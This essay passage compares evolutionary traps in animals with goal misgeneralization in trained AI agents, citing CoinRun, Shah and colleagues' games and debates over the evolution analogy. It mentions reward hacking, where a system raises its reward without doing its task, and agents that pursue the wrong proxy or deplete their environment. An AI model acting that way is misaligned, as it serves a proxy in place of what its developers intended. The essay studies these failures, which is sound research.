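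The insect above a light is harder to classify than the table suggests. Selection favoured the reflex of turning the back to the light because it kept insects upright and flying. An insect that turns over above a light can no longer fly, so by Shah and colleagues' definition this is a failure of capability, like that of the agent with the upside-down view. The insect could still be called competent if its goal were taken to be keeping its back to the light, since it does this until it reaches the ground. A moth orbiting a light is an intermediate case, because it stays in the air but may be unable to leave.

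Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for whether behaviour counts as pursuing a goal. They compare how likely an agent's path is under a mixture of possible goals with how likely it is under a mixture of "devices", policies that do not optimize for anything. If the path is more likely under the goals and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal.

Suppose a system with four possible moves goes right ten times. A device that moved at random would do this about once in a million tries (1/4¹⁰). Now suppose an agent has one of 100 equally likely goals, and one of these, "reach the right-hand end", predicts each move with 90% probability. That goal alone gives the path a probability of 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0035, which is over 3,000 times higher. But if one device in 100 follows the rule "usually go right" with the same accuracy, the path is about as probable for a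 device as for an agent. Whether the system counts as an agent therefore depends on which rules the researcher includes among the devices. A hatchling that turns toward the brightest part of the horizon could count as either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines the assumptions behind inferring goals from behavior in this way and behind looking for them in a system's internal mechanism.

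The distinction affects which remedies work, even if the boundary is partly a matter of choice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using predictions of what its actions will do. Better predictions would usually reduce its mistakes, but a system that values the wrong outcomes would also get better at bringing them about. Similarly, stronger flippers would take a hatchling to the road sooner. But a stronger sense of gravity should help an insect near a lamp. In Fabian and colleagues' steering rule, if the correction toward vertical were as strong as the correction toward the lamp, the insect's back would point halfway between the two instead of fifteen sixteenths of the way to the lamp.

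### Proxies that fail under pressure

A lamp gains nothing from misleading turtles, but other proxies fail because someone or something benefits from exploiting them. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) begins with colonial Hanoi, where French officials tried to reduce the number of rats by paying a bounty for rat tails, a proxy for dead rats. People cut off tails and left the rats alive, and some bred rats to collect more money.

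John and colleagues argue that the same pressure arises in brains, markets, evolution and AI. It requires feedback that rewards or selects based on a proxy, and a system complicated enough to offer ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal. Nobody has to cheat on purpose. In some fish and birds, for example, females prefer redder males, and some males have evolved pigments or feather structures that make them look redder but take fewer resources to produce. John and colleagues also compare the environment where an organism evolved with the one where developers train an AI system. In both cases, the proxy reflects a limited set of conditions, while future conditions are unlimited.

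After commentaries on their article, John and colleagues distinguished two kinds of failure. In closed proxy failure, pursuing the proxy makes it a worse guide to the goal, as in Hanoi. In open proxy failure, the proxy is poor for some other reason. Most animal traps are open failures. Street lamps attract hatchlings, but they were not selected for doing so, and the beach does not get brighter when hatchlings crawl toward them. The cuckoo chick is a closed failure because its hosts feed young according to their mouths and calls, and selection favoured cuckoos that exploited this.

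CoinRun resembles the lamp cases because the researchers moved the coin, and nothing the agent did caused the change. A system that raises its reward without doing its task is more like Hanoi's rat breeders. The best-known animal traps therefore illustrate what happens when conditions change around a fixed rule, but they provide little evidence that optimizing a proxy makes the proxy fail.

Pernu, one of the commentators, thought it misleading to speak of goals and agents in all these systems, and preferred the language of control engineering. Pernu also pointed out that addiction is a success for the brain's dopamine system, and argued that the larger system should determine the correct goal. John and colleagues replied that a controller's target state is already a goal in their sense, and that the larger system does not always deserve priority. For example, a company that makes its customers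 addicted increases profit, the market's proxy, but harms the customers.

Nonacs questioned one of John and colleagues' animal examples. Some newborn marsupials race to reach their mother's teats, and there are too few teats for all of them. John and colleagues think this favours strong forearms over general health. Nonacs argued that the failure should be limited because the winners later become mothers themselves. John and colleagues answered that a newborn still has to win the race first, but they accepted that one can always describe a system as succeeding at some goal. This is less of a problem for CoinRun, where the researchers wrote down in advance what earned a reward, than for animals, where biologists have to infer what selection favoured.

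Bartlett objected to treating the selection of traits like the selection of actions, because a person can choose an action for a purpose, while natural selection can only remove what fails or keep what works. John and colleagues replied that they meant only that the two processes play similar roles. Training a network also differs from natural selection, because the usual method, gradient descent, does more than discard unsuccessful networks. It calculates which small change to each weight should improve the score.

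### The case against the evolution analogy

Hubinger and colleagues did not expect their comparison with evolution to hold up under close scrutiny. They called it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Others have used it to support stronger claims, including that AI systems will suddenly gain abilities much faster than training can supply them, just as human civilization outpaced biological evolution. Pope (2023) rejects that argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

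Pope points out that each generation of animals goes through many billions of learning steps in total, but that what they learn is lost when they die. Natural selection then slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. Humans advanced quickly once they could pass on much more of what they learned, and Pope argues that AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove.

Critics replied that an event we can explain can still be evidence about similar events. Some also thought that Pope had oversimplified evolutionary history, since animals can pass on some of what they learn. Young quolls, for example, may learn from their mothers to avoid toads. Pope's argument is also about how fast abilities grow, whereas evolutionary traps are about what existing abilities are used for. A trained system could therefore still follow the wrong cue even if Pope is right about the sudden jump.

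A more direct objection is that training sets each weight in a network, whereas genes influence the brain's structure indirectly and experience fills in much of the rest. People may care about food and love more than about their number of descendants partly because genes cannot easily encode a wish for descendants. Developers might be able to install the goal they want more precisely than genes can.

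This objection applies more strongly to comparisons with humans than to comparisons with animals that act before they have learned much. Gull chicks hatched in an incubator peck at rods, and turtle hatchlings head for the brightest horizon on their first crawl. Selection shaped these responses fairly directly, yet they still depend on proxies. Training also set every weight in the CoinRun agent directly, and the agent still ran past the coin. Precise control over the weights does not prevent this if the goal and the proxy always occur together in training.

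Developers can, however, change the training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. Natural selection would respond far more slowly. Suppose 2% of hatchlings in every generation met a lamp and died if they followed it. An inherited rule for ignoring lamps would improve survival by about 2%, if it did no harm on dark beaches. The rule would take about 455 generations to spread from 1% of hatchlings to 99%, or nearly 14,000 years at 30 years per generation.

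But developers have to know what to vary. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Some agents were trained on 25-step games, where monsters were nearly always present. When these agents later played for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step games solved the problem because those games included periods without monsters. A developer who had never watched a longer game might not have noticed the problem.

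Developers can look inside a network far more easily than biologists can record every cell in a toad's brain, and doing so could reveal a proxy before it causes harm. But they still have to work out what goal, if any, the network's activity amounts to, a question Ewert's recordings did not settle for toads. A developer might need only an accurate prediction of what the system will do, provided it holds in the conditions where the system will be used.

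Retraining also works only if the first failure is recoverable. Shah and colleagues let an agent keep learning while it chopped down trees for reward. As it became more skilful, it cleared nearly all of them, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. When the researchers made regrowth impossible once the trees were gone, the agent never recovered. Unlike a hatchling, this agent changed its surroundings itself, by getting better at chopping.

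These examples don't show how often trained systems follow the wrong proxy. Langosco and colleagues altered their games to separate a goal from a proxy, and most of Shah and colleagues' examples were also designed to do this, though not the one in which an agent followed its partner. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose a sample of trained systems and changes in conditions before knowing the results, then count how many systems stayed competent but pursued the wrong thing.
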